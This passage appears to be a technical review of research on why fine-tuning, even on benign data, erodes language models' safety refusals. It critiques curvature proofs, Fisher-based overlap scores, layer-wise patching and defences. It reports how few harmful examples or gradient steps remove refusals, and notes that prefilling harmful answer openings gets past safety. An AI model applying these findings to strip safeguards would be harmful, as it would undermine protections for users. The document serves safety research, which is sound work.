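Suppose a model with 1.7 billion parameters has 100 equally sensitive directions and no curvature in the others. On average, a random update does one 17-millionth as much damage as an equally long update along a sensitive direction. Springer and colleagues also prove that the damage from a random update is rarely far from this average. By this reasoning, training on school mathematics should not affect refusals.

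Large models tolerate random parameter changes well. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) moved three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters along random directions in parameter space, then retested each on safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The scores hardly changed up to some distance and collapsed beyond it. Different random directions gave nearly identical results.

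The result was very different when they searched for the most damaging direction. At the smallest distance they plotted, the models had already lost every ability tested. Fine-tuning directions in Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two extremes:

- The direction from the model to its developers' own fine-tuned version, whose training data resembled the original data, behaved much like a random one.
- One pass through Alpaca gave a narrower and steeper curve.
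- Ten steps on harmful data gave a direction along which the model quickly lost all its abilities and replied only with phrases such as "Sure, here is".

Chen and colleagues call only the first case "benign", but Alpaca is also benign data in the usual sense. They scaled all the directions to the same length, so the experiment compares directions, not the distances that real training covers.

Real updates differ from random ones because the training data determine them. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that this alone can force changes elsewhere. In a linear model, gradient descent can move the parameters only within the span of the gradients at the training examples. To fit those examples, it has to move at least $\|r_0\|/\sigma_{\max}$, where $r_0$ is the initial error and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest amount by which a unit move can change the outputs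 on the examples. Suppose every unit move within that span also changes the outputs on some other set of prompts by at least $\gamma_{\mathrm{ov}}$. The total change on those prompts is then at least

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{ov}} \, \frac{\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}.$$

Awasthi and colleagues extend the bound to non-linear models, up to a constant factor, if training moves the parameters only a little, so small movement alone does not prevent side effects. Their proof uses squared loss instead of cross-entropy, and they tested the bound on linear and simple non-linear models. The bound also weakens as the training set grows, because it depends on the least influential direction in the span. Even so, it offers a simpler explanation of side effects than curvature does, namely that the update overlaps with other behaviour from the first step.

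### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues separate this direct overlap from a slower mechanism. They treat training as a gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps:

$$\dot\theta(t) = -g(\theta(t)).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and the time $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. $P$ is the projection onto the sensitive subspace, which is spanned by the $d$ leading eigenvectors of $F$.

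In the first-order regime, the initial gradient already has a component of length $c$ in the sensitive subspace, so the parameters move about $ct$ within that subspace. If every sensitive direction has an eigenvalue of at least $\lambda$, the local law gives a loss of at least about $\frac{1}{2}\lambda c^2 t^2$.

The second-order regime covers fine-tuning that starts out almost perpendicular to the sensitive subspace. Its three requirements make up the Alignment Instability Condition:

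1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The $d$ leading eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the remaining ones add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so $\|Pg\| \leq \varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The fine-tuning loss bends the path into the sensitive subspace, so $\|F^{1/2} P H g\| \geq \gamma$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

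The product $Hg$ appears because it is the acceleration of the path. The velocity is $-g$, and as the parameters move, the gradient changes at the rate $H\dot\theta = -Hg$, so the velocity changes at the rate $+Hg$. To second order, the parameters are therefore at

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3).$$

The proof applies $F^{1/2}P$ to both sides, which keeps only the sensitive part and weights it by its effect on the answers. The second condition limits the first term, and the third makes the second term at least $\gamma t^2/2$. The result is

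$$\big\|F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\big\| \;\geq\; \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon\,t - O(t^3),$$

with $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest eigenvalue of $F$. By the local law, the alignment loss is half the square of the left-hand side. If the first term on the right dominates, the loss is at least about $\gamma^2t^4/8$.

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 4 in the first-order regime, where damage grows as $t^2$, and by 16 in the curvature regime, where it grows as $t^4$. Springer and colleagues offer the fourth power as an explanation for rapid safety collapse. But early in training $t^4$ is much smaller than $t^2$, so direct overlap does more damage than curvature unless the overlap is very weak. Fourth-power growth looks rapid only compared with a first-order forecast of no damage.

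### An example with two parameters

In the following invented model, parameter $a$ controls performance on the new task and parameter $s$ controls safety. The two losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{FT}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 + 0.5\,a s, \qquad L_{\mathrm{align}} = 50\,s^2.$$

Training starts at $a = s = 0$. The gradient there is $g = (-1, 0)$, so the first step changes only $a$, and a first-order check finds no risk to safety.

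The term $0.5\,as$ couples the two parameters. The gradient with respect to $s$ is $0.5a$, which stops being zero as soon as $a$ moves. Since $a$ grows at first like $t$, $s$ changes at the rate $-0.5t$ and reaches about $-t^2/4$. The alignment loss is then

$$50 \left(\frac{t^2}{4}\right)^2 = 3.125\,t^4.$$

The general formula gives the same answer. The Fisher eigenvalue for $s$ is 100, because $50s^2$ is half of $100s^2$. The acceleration $Hg$ is $(-1, -0.5)$, so $\gamma = \sqrt{100} \times 0.5 = 5$, and $\gamma^2/8 = 3.125$.

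| $t$ | $3.125\,t^4$ | Exact alignment loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00031 | 0.00029 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0044 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.062 |
| 1.0 | 3.125 | 1.76 |

The fourth power describes only the start of the run. Between $t = 0.2$ and $t = 0.4$, the exact loss grows by a factor of 14, instead of the 16 that a fourth power would give. By $t = 1$, the leading term is nearly twice the exact value.

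### Gaps in the proof

Springer and colleagues state the final result as a loss of at least a constant times $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, but their proof ends with $\gamma^2t^4$. The second form is correct because the definition of $\gamma$ already includes the Fisher matrix. The factor $\lambda$ would belong there only if $\gamma$ measured the acceleration without the Fisher weighting. In the example, where $\lambda = 100$, including it would give $312.5\,t^4$ instead of $3.125\,t^4$.

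The bound also says nothing until the curvature term exceeds the initial overlap, which happens at

$$t = \frac{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

Adding $0.05s$ to the fine-tuning loss in the example gives the first gradient a sensitive component one-twentieth the size of the main one. The threshold is then $t = 0.2$. Before then, direct overlap moves $s$ further than curvature does, and the alignment loss initially grows as $t^2$. Subtracting $0.05s$ instead makes the two effects oppose each other, so the alignment loss returns to zero at about $t = 0.2$ before rising again. In a real model, nobody knows whether the threshold comes early in the run or after it ends.

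A more serious gap concerns the error term. The local law has an error of order $\|\Delta\theta\|^3$. Since the parameters move a distance proportional to $t$, that error can be of order $t^3$, which for small $t$ is larger than the $t^4$ that the proof is meant to establish. In the first example the alignment loss is exactly quadratic, so the problem doesn't arise. It does arise if the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{align}} = 50\left(s + \tfrac{1}{4}a^2\right)^2.$$

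At the starting point, this example has the same Fisher matrix as before, and all three conditions hold with the same numbers. But $a^2/4$ grows like $t^2/4$ while $s$ falls like $-t^2/4$, and the two cancel. The exact alignment loss at $t = 0.4$ is 0.003 instead of 0.062. The loss initially grows as $t^6$, so the three conditions don't guarantee quartic growth.

The cancellation is possible because the sensitive direction turns as $a$ changes. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues use a standard theorem from matrix perturbation theory to bound how fast the sensitive subspace can rotate, given the gap between its eigenvalues and the rest. Their extended result requires $\gamma$ to exceed a constant $\rho$ that measures the rotation, which rules out the example above. This condition belongs with the other three because the rotation term grows as $t^2$, just like the drift it counteracts.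 The main text, however, describes rotation as adding only constant factors and lower-order corrections.

Rotation of the sensitive subspace also matters for the claim that existing defences must fail. Some defences remove the sensitive component from every update. In the first example, such a defence would keep $s$ at zero for the whole run and prevent all the damage, despite the curvature coupling. The drift theorem doesn't apply, because it describes training without a defence. In the example with the turning direction, the same defence increases the damage. At $t = 0.4$, the alignment loss is 0.037 with the defence and 0.003 without it. A fixed projection can therefore fail because the sensitive subspace rotates. The subspace seems to change in practice. Guo and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning changes the Fisher geometry of safety, mostly by making some later parts of the network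 more sensitive.

Four of the eight researchers behind the theory have since summarized it more cautiously. In February 2026, they wrote that curvature "systematically steers" training into sensitive regions and that degradation is structurally inevitable under their condition. The abstract of *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026), posted in June, says that curvature "can induce" such drift and that static protection "can fail", which fits the mathematics better. The abstract still calls the three properties sufficient to guarantee degradation, which is too strong if their definitions are unchanged.

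### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on each of seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The scores below are mean harmfulness ratings on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
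| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 examples of risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful requests with compliant answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Other researchers had selected the Alpaca examples because their gradients in an older Llama model resembled those of harmful data. Springer and colleagues call both these examples and the two kinds of bad advice "seemingly benign", although only the Alpaca examples are ordinary instructions with ordinary answers.

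The paper reports that its three categories of data produced distinct levels of harmfulness. That is roughly true for Llama with full fine-tuning. When Qwen was fine-tuned with LoRA, however, 100 ordinary mathematics problems did more damage than the selected Alpaca examples and almost as much as bad medical advice. A theory that predicts damage has to explain both why datasets differ in their effects and why the same mathematics problems hardly affected Llama.

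**The low-rank test.** To check the first part of their condition, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers from the BeaverTails collection. A full Fisher matrix would be far too large, so they took each weight matrix separately and used random projection to compress each of its gradients to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell off sharply in every layer, but the method itself causes some of that drop. If each answer contributes one gradient, the estimated matrix can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096 for any model. Only the decline within those 100 is evidence about the model, and a test with several thousand answers would be more informative.

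**The overlap score.** The main experiment compares harmfulness with an overlap score, which applies the local law to each weight matrix without the factor of one-half:

$$\mathrm{OS} = \big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^\top F \,\big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big).$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights after fine-tuning, $\mathrm{vec}$ flattens it into a vector, and $R$ is the random projection. With full fine-tuning, the harmful data and both kinds of bad advice scored clearly higher than the summaries, the random Alpaca examples and the mathematics problems.

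The selected Alpaca examples were the exception. They raised harmfulness to 3.68 in Qwen and 3.70 in Llama, yet their overlap scores didn't stand out from those of the benign datasets. This case matters most for benign fine-tuning, because a person who reads the data can spot bad medical advice without an overlap score. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the projection or the diversity of Alpaca may be to blame. Noise is plausible because projection to 4,096 numbers raises the typical cosine similarity between two unrelated directions in a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix from about 1/2,048 to about 1/64, which could easily hide a weak overlap.

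For LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues give two possible reasons. The first is that LoRA may add strong new directions to the weight matrices, so that a Fisher matrix computed before training no longer applies. The second is that LoRA may strengthen the curvature coupling, which they think a first-order score would miss. The second reason is hard to accept, because the score uses the total change in the weights, which already includes any drift that curvature caused. More likely, the LoRA updates went beyond the region where the local law is accurate, or the projected estimate was too noisy.

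The score can be computed only after fine-tuning the model, because its formula contains $\Delta W$. It therefore can't screen a dataset before training, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk in advance from only the training data and a precomputed Fisher matrix. It can still flag a fine-tuned model before a safety test.

None of these experiments tests the second-order mechanism. A high overlap score doesn't show whether the update overlapped with the sensitive subspace from the start or curved into it later. Springer and colleagues measured neither $\gamma$ nor the growth of the loss over time, and they consider the necessary curvature estimates too computationally demanding.

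The full Hessian is impractical to compute, but $\gamma$ requires only the product $Hg$, which automatic differentiation can compute with roughly as much compute as a few gradients. The average squared dot product of $Hg$ with the gradients of a few hundred safe answers would then estimate $\gamma^2$, apart from a small contribution from the less sensitive directions. Testing the fourth power would be even easier. It would take frequent checkpoints from one run and a log-log plot of utility loss against $t$, which should have a slope of 2 in the first-order regime and 4 in the second-order regime.

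Two results also give reason to doubt that fine-tuning usually starts perpendicular to the sensitive subspace. The bound from Awasthi and colleagues describes side effects with no such delay. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) describes the loss of earlier training as movement in a persistent direction set by early training, although that direction isn't a Fisher eigenvector.

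The closest measurement of second-order effects comes from a much smaller language model, Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* tracks this model as further training on general text undoes an earlier fine-tuning. At each step, it splits the change in loss on the earlier fine-tuning data into a first-order and a second-order part. The second-order part mattered more when the earlier training mix had contained a higher share of fine-tuning data. This is evidence that a behaviour can be fragile because it sits in a sharply curved region. But the paper measures only the curvature of the behaviour being lost, which corresponds to $F$. How the new task's loss bends the path, which corresponds to $H$, remains unmeasured.

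### Basins and ellipsoids

In 2024, Peng and colleagues described the region in which a model stays safe as a "safety basin". Small random changes to the parameters left a model's safety intact, but changes beyond a certain size made it drop sharply. Chen and colleagues extended this idea to other abilities. Pretraining creates a wide basin for basic language ability, and later training creates basins inside it for mathematics, coding and safety. The safety basin was as wide as the basic one in the Llama and Qwen models they tested but much narrower in the Mistral model, so they expect fine-tuning to damage Mistral's safety more easily.

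The flat floor and steep walls of a basin are compatible with the smooth bowl that the local law describes, because a benchmark that counts answers as right or wrong can make a gradual change look sudden. A test with greedy decoding also does this.

Basin width in random directions says little about fine-tuning, which the Alpaca direction already showed. Chen and colleagues nevertheless derive a guarantee from it that covers every direction. They consider a smoothed model, which adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each parameter before answering. The noise blurs any cliff in the landscape, so a benchmark score between 0 and 1 can change by at most

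$$\frac{\|\Delta\theta\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues put the safety basin at $\sigma = 0.003$. Random noise of that size moves the 7 billion parameters a total distance of about 250, and the model stays safe. But their guarantee is uninformative beyond a distance of 0.0075, where the formula allows the score to change by 1. AdamW typically changes each parameter by about the learning rate in its first steps, so at a rate of $10^{-5}$, a single full fine-tuning step would cover a distance of about 0.8. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose, and it places no useful limit on how much ordinary fine-tuning can change the score. They report that the basins are easy to widen fivefold, but that wouldn't extend the guarantee far enough to cover even one such step.

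The Fisher matrix gives a region that takes direction into account. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, define the safe updates as those whose predicted damage stays within a budget $\epsilon$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta \leq \epsilon.$$

This region is an ellipsoid that extends $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda}$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, so it is narrow in sensitive directions and long in all others. With a budget of 0.005 in the two-parameter example, $s$ can move by only 0.01, while $a$ can move as far as the task requires. Measuring a basin along random directions gives a single width, which mostly reflects the insensitive directions.

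On Llama-3-8B, Batra and colleagues compared predicted with actual damage for 30 tasks and found an $R^2$ of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is the best support so far for the local law in a model of that size. It doesn't support curvature coupling, because the law applies to a given update regardless of how training produced it. Using the law also requires a good estimate of $F$. A common shortcut keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, and its agreement with the full version was lower, at 0.887.

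Batra and colleagues also derive a quadratic law for the erosion of alignment over a sequence of fine-tuning jobs. Such a law can arise if every job moves the model by the same amount in the same sensitive direction, because ten jobs then move it ten times as far and do a hundred times the damage. This quadratic growth is the pattern of the first-order regime, and it doesn't contradict the fourth power, which applies to the beginning of a single run.

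Springer and colleagues call for methods that take curvature into account, and some now exist. For example, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach and colleagues, 2026) uses second-order optimization after fine-tuning to make harmful answers less likely again while preserving task performance.

### Two reasons for a slow start and a fast fall

During fine-tuning, safety scores sometimes stay flat and then drop quickly. Springer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the fourth power. The factor $S(1-S)$ in the formula for the alignment score produces the same pattern without curvature coupling.

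If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of a safe answer by the same amount in every step, as a constant first-order force does, a model that starts at $S = 0.999$ changes as follows.

| Share of the run completed | Fall in log-odds | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| One quarter | 2.3 | 1.0% |
| Half | 4.6 | 9.1% |
| Three quarters | 6.9 | 50% |
| All | 9.2 | 91% |

The share of unsafe answers rises by 41 percentage points in the third quarter of the run, although the log-odds fall no more in that quarter than in the first.

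The two explanations make opposite assumptions about the curvature around an aligned model. Springer and colleagues place alignment in a sharply curved region, where small parameter changes do a lot of damage. But for a single choice between refusing and complying, the Fisher information of the refusal logit is $S(1-S)$, which is close to zero when the model almost always refuses, so the region is flat for that choice. The model can still be sensitive in some directions if a small parameter change moves the logit a long way or alters the wording of the refusals.

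The flatness also limits how far the local law stays accurate. The logit has to fall by 6.9 to lower the refusal probability from 0.999 to 0.5. The local law gives a divergence of 0.024 for that change, but the exact divergence is 0.69, about 29 times as much. A Fisher matrix computed on a very safe model can therefore badly underestimate the divergence when refusal collapses.

A tester could distinguish the two mechanisms by recording the log-odds of refusal on a fixed set of prompts every few steps and plotting them against $t$. If $S(1-S)$ alone causes the slow start, the log-odds should fall in a straight line from the first step. If training starts perpendicular to the sensitive subspace and curves into it, the log-odds should fall slowly at first, with the drop growing in proportion to $t^2$.

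The horizontal axis has to show the accumulated learning rate, not the number of steps, because many runs begin with a warm-up in which the learning rate rises steadily from zero. During the warm-up, the accumulated rate grows with the square of the number of steps, which would look just like curvature on a plot against steps.

A second test is to use prompts that the model refuses about half the time. $S(1-S)$ is at its maximum on these prompts, so the explanation based on it predicts no slow start, while the curvature explanation still predicts one. Both mechanisms could also operate in the same run, in which case the log-odds would curve and the borderline prompts would still fail first.

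## Where in the network alignment is lost

The formulas so far treat a model's parameters as one long list, but they are grouped into layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Each contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a vector maintained at each position. After the last layer, the model rescales this vector and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to produce the logits. If refusals disappear because a few layers change, a developer could monitor or protect those layers.

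Guo and colleagues trace the loss of alignment to the last layers. They argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. Their measurements support part of this explanation, but one of the most striking results follows largely from how the method works.

### How much the models lost

Guo and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as released and after extra training on 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples for five passes in batches of 20, which is only 25 gradient steps. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to the 330 harmful prompts from the 2023 experiments and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Each figure is an average over two seeds.

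| Starting model | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

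Training on 100 Dolly examples did similar damage. So did training on Alpaca after alignment with DPO instead of supervised refusals, where the Alpaca training raised Llama from 0% to 67%.

The paper calls the loss of general ability mild, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The Llama versions lost 31% to 42% of their score above that level, while the Qwen versions lost 6% to 10%. Accuracy on the science questions used as a control also fell more in Llama (from 90.9% to 77.4%) than in Qwen (from 96.1% to 91.4%). The Qwen results are therefore better evidence that refusals are more fragile than other abilities. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the Llama versions scored 28% to 31% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, so the damage by then was not specific to refusals.

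### Sharpness, layer by layer

To find where refusals are most sensitive, Guo and colleagues estimated a separate Fisher matrix for each weight matrix in each layer, using the gradients of the target refusals to 100 harmful prompts. They took the largest eigenvalue of each Fisher matrix as the sharpness of the corresponding weight matrix.

In the starting model, sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science. Extra safety training then lowered the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on the 100 harmless examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the MLP's result into the residual stream. For science questions, sharpness in that matrix rose only 1.2-fold.

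Guo and colleagues conclude that small updates can easily disturb refusals because the computation that produces them passes through sharply curved late layers. The timing doesn't quite fit this explanation, because sharpness at the end of a run describes how the fine-tuned model would respond to the next update, while the damage began in the aligned model, which was flat. Measuring sharpness every few steps would show whether it rises before refusals fail or only as they fail. The confidence intervals on the 11.2-fold rise also leave out differences between training runs, because they come from repeating only the Fisher estimate.

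### Certainty can look like flatness

There is a further difficulty with the hundredfold drop. A model that almost always refuses has a low Fisher value for that choice anyway, and fixed refusal targets exaggerate the effect. If $m$ is the refusal logit minus the compliance logit, the refusal probability is $q = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the gradient for the parameters $\theta_b$ of one weight matrix is

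$$\nabla_{\theta_b} \log q = (1-q)\,\nabla_{\theta_b} m.$$

The measured Fisher value contains the square of this gradient, so it has a factor of $(1-q)^2$, which shrinks even if the parameters affect the margin $m$ as strongly as before.

| Refusal probability $q$ | $(1-q)^2$, fixed refusal targets | $q(1-q)$, the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 96.7% | 0.0011 | 0.032 |
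| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

Guo and colleagues measure a Fisher matrix with fixed targets, which falls a hundredfold when the model's certainty rises from 90% to 99%. The version used in the theory of curvature, which they define in their appendix, averages over the model's own answers and would fall only about ninefold. They also drew the 100 prompts from the set used for the larger safety training, so the aligned model had probably become very sure of those particular refusals, and the apparent flattening may mostly reflect that confidence.

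Confidence explains the pattern across layers after fine-tuning less well. In this simple model, $(1-q)^2$ multiplies every layer by the same number, so it can't flatten the middle layers while sharpening the last one. This argument isn't conclusive, because real refusals have many tokens and different layers may matter for different tokens. Still, the contrast between layers is better evidence of a real change than the hundredfold drop is. Using the gradient of $m$ itself, on refusals that the model hasn't trained on, would remove the confidence factor.

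These findings appear to contradict Springer and colleagues, who place alignment in sharply curved directions. The disagreement is partly verbal, because their condition requires only that a few directions hold most of the curvature, and a model can satisfy it at any overall level of sharpness. The local law also predicts that if the curvature really were a hundred times lower, an update of the same size would do a hundredth of the damage. Yet the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples still went from 0% to 59.6% unsafe answers, and the Qwen version ended slightly worse than the released model. Either the flatness is largely an artefact of confidence, or these runs went far beyond the region where the local law holds, or both.

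### Reading refusals before the last layer

Fisher values describe parameters, so Guo and colleagues also looked at what the network computes on harmful prompts. The logit lens takes the residual vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and sends it straight through the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as if the network ended there:

$$z_\ell = W_U \, \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_\ell).$$

They computed a margin by subtracting the highest logit among a set of compliance tokens from the highest logit among a set of refusal tokens. A positive margin means the top refusal token has the higher logit.

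In the aligned Llama model, the refusal logit rose through the late layers and exceeded the compliance logit near the output. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal logit still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and went higher. Guo and colleagues infer from this that safety-relevant information survives fine-tuning but compliance outweighs it.

That reading needs a control with harmless prompts. If the refusal logit rises just as much after those, the rise only shows that refusal words remain plausible openings. It would show that the model still recognizes harm only if it were larger after harmful requests. The lens is also less reliable in early layers, because the unembedding matrix is trained to decode the last layer's output.

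### Swapping activations between models

Activation patching replaces an observation with an intervention. A program runs the fine-tuned model on a harmful prompt, overwrites its residual vector after one layer with the vector from the aligned model on the same prompt, and lets the remaining layers continue. The effect of the patch is

$$\mathrm{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{m^{(\ell)} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}},$$

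where $m^{(\ell)}$ is the final margin after the patch. If the aligned model's margin were +8 and the fine-tuned model's −4, an effect of 96.9% would mean a margin of about +7.6.

Guo and colleagues used the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples, which had reached 59.6% unsafe answers, and patched only the position that produces the first token of the answer. Patching from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one after the last layer gave 96.9%. Patching in the reverse direction turned the margin negative.

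The paper calls the last layer's computation the dominant cause of the change, but the patch can't show that. Only the rescaling and the unembedding follow the last layer, so a patch there supplies almost the finished logits. It would restore nearly 100% of the lost margin regardless of which layers caused the loss. If fine-tuning lowered the margin by the same amount in each of the 32 layers, patching after layer 16 would restore half of the loss, and patching after layer 32 would restore all of it. The effect would be largest at the last layer even though every layer contributed equally.

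The informative quantity is how much the effect of patching jumps from one layer to the next. Guo and colleagues report that the effect becomes dominant only at the final layer, and a steep jump there suggests that late processing matters. But an early patch at one position can fail because later layers also use the other positions, which still hold the fine-tuned model's vectors. Swapping only the last layer's weights between the two models would be a cleaner test.

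### Is conflict with the training data necessary?

Earlier researchers attributed the loss of alignment to a minority of harmless examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful data. To test this, Guo and colleagues used two published ranking methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples that seemed least likely to conflict with safety, then trained on them.

| Llama version | Random 100 | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 |
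|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Models fine-tuned on the least conflicting examples still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the prompts, so removing a few outliers wouldn't have kept these models safe. But the choice of examples made a difference of up to 29 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all the subsets did comparable damage. In one case, the supposedly safer examples did more harm than random ones.

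The test also doesn't show that conflict is unnecessary. Method 1 compares each example's gradient with one from harmful data. The lowest-ranked examples conflict less than the rest of Alpaca, but training on them could still lower $S$ from the first step. Showing that the loss of alignment is generic drift would require estimating the gradient of $S$ and showing that the chosen examples don't push against it.

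### Restricting or flattening the update

If the damage comes from sharp late layers, gentler updates should reduce it. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA with rank 32 and adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM). Before each step, ASAM shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the training loss most, then uses the gradient at that point for the update. This steers training towards regions where the loss is flat. The figures are shares of unsafe answers.

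| Starting model | Full, 100 | ASAM, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Full, 5,000 | ASAM, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 52.1% | 21.2% |
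| Qwen, 10,000 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

With 100 examples, LoRA prevented most of the damage. ASAM helped Qwen a great deal but lowered Llama's rate by only 8 to 18 points. Both methods protected the models less after 5,000 examples. The paper attributes the early benefit to lower sharpness in the late layers, but it gives no Fisher measurements for the LoRA or ASAM models. ASAM flattens the loss on Alpaca, but that doesn't necessarily make refusals less sensitive. LoRA may have changed the model less, since it also preserved MMLU almost perfectly at 100 examples.

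The LoRA runs provide better evidence of selective damage than the headline result does. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the released Llama model gave 44.8% unsafe answers but still scored 65.3% on MMLU, about 3 points below where it started, so general forgetting can't explain the loss of safety.

### What quick recovery proves

Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples were enough to bring the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. They infer that the safety-relevant representations had survived fine-tuning. But the models might have recovered this quickly even if those representations had been lost, because refusing might be easy to learn afresh. The paper also doesn't report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests.

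Their other argument is based on the fixed refusal opening, which cut the unsafe rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. They reason that the opening teaches the model nothing, so the knowledge must still be there.

An earlier experiment undercuts this inference. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did the same with base models that had never had safety training. Starting answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma-7B. Pretraining on large amounts of text teaches a model that apologies rarely precede instructions for a crime, so a refusal opening can make a model look safe whether or not any safety training survived.

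### The first few tokens

Alignment loss can be located by position in the answer as well as by layer. The now outdated chat models that Qi, Panda and colleagues studied usually opened their refusals with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began 96.1% of its answers to harmful prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, which means alignment had mostly changed how answers begin. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

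Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the same positions, the first few tokens. The loss and its gradients were largest there, where an aligned model assigns compliance the lowest probability. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two fine-tuning steps and to 87.9% after six.

The best evidence for benign data comes from protecting those positions. Qi, Panda and colleagues multiplied the gradient at token $t$ by

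$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

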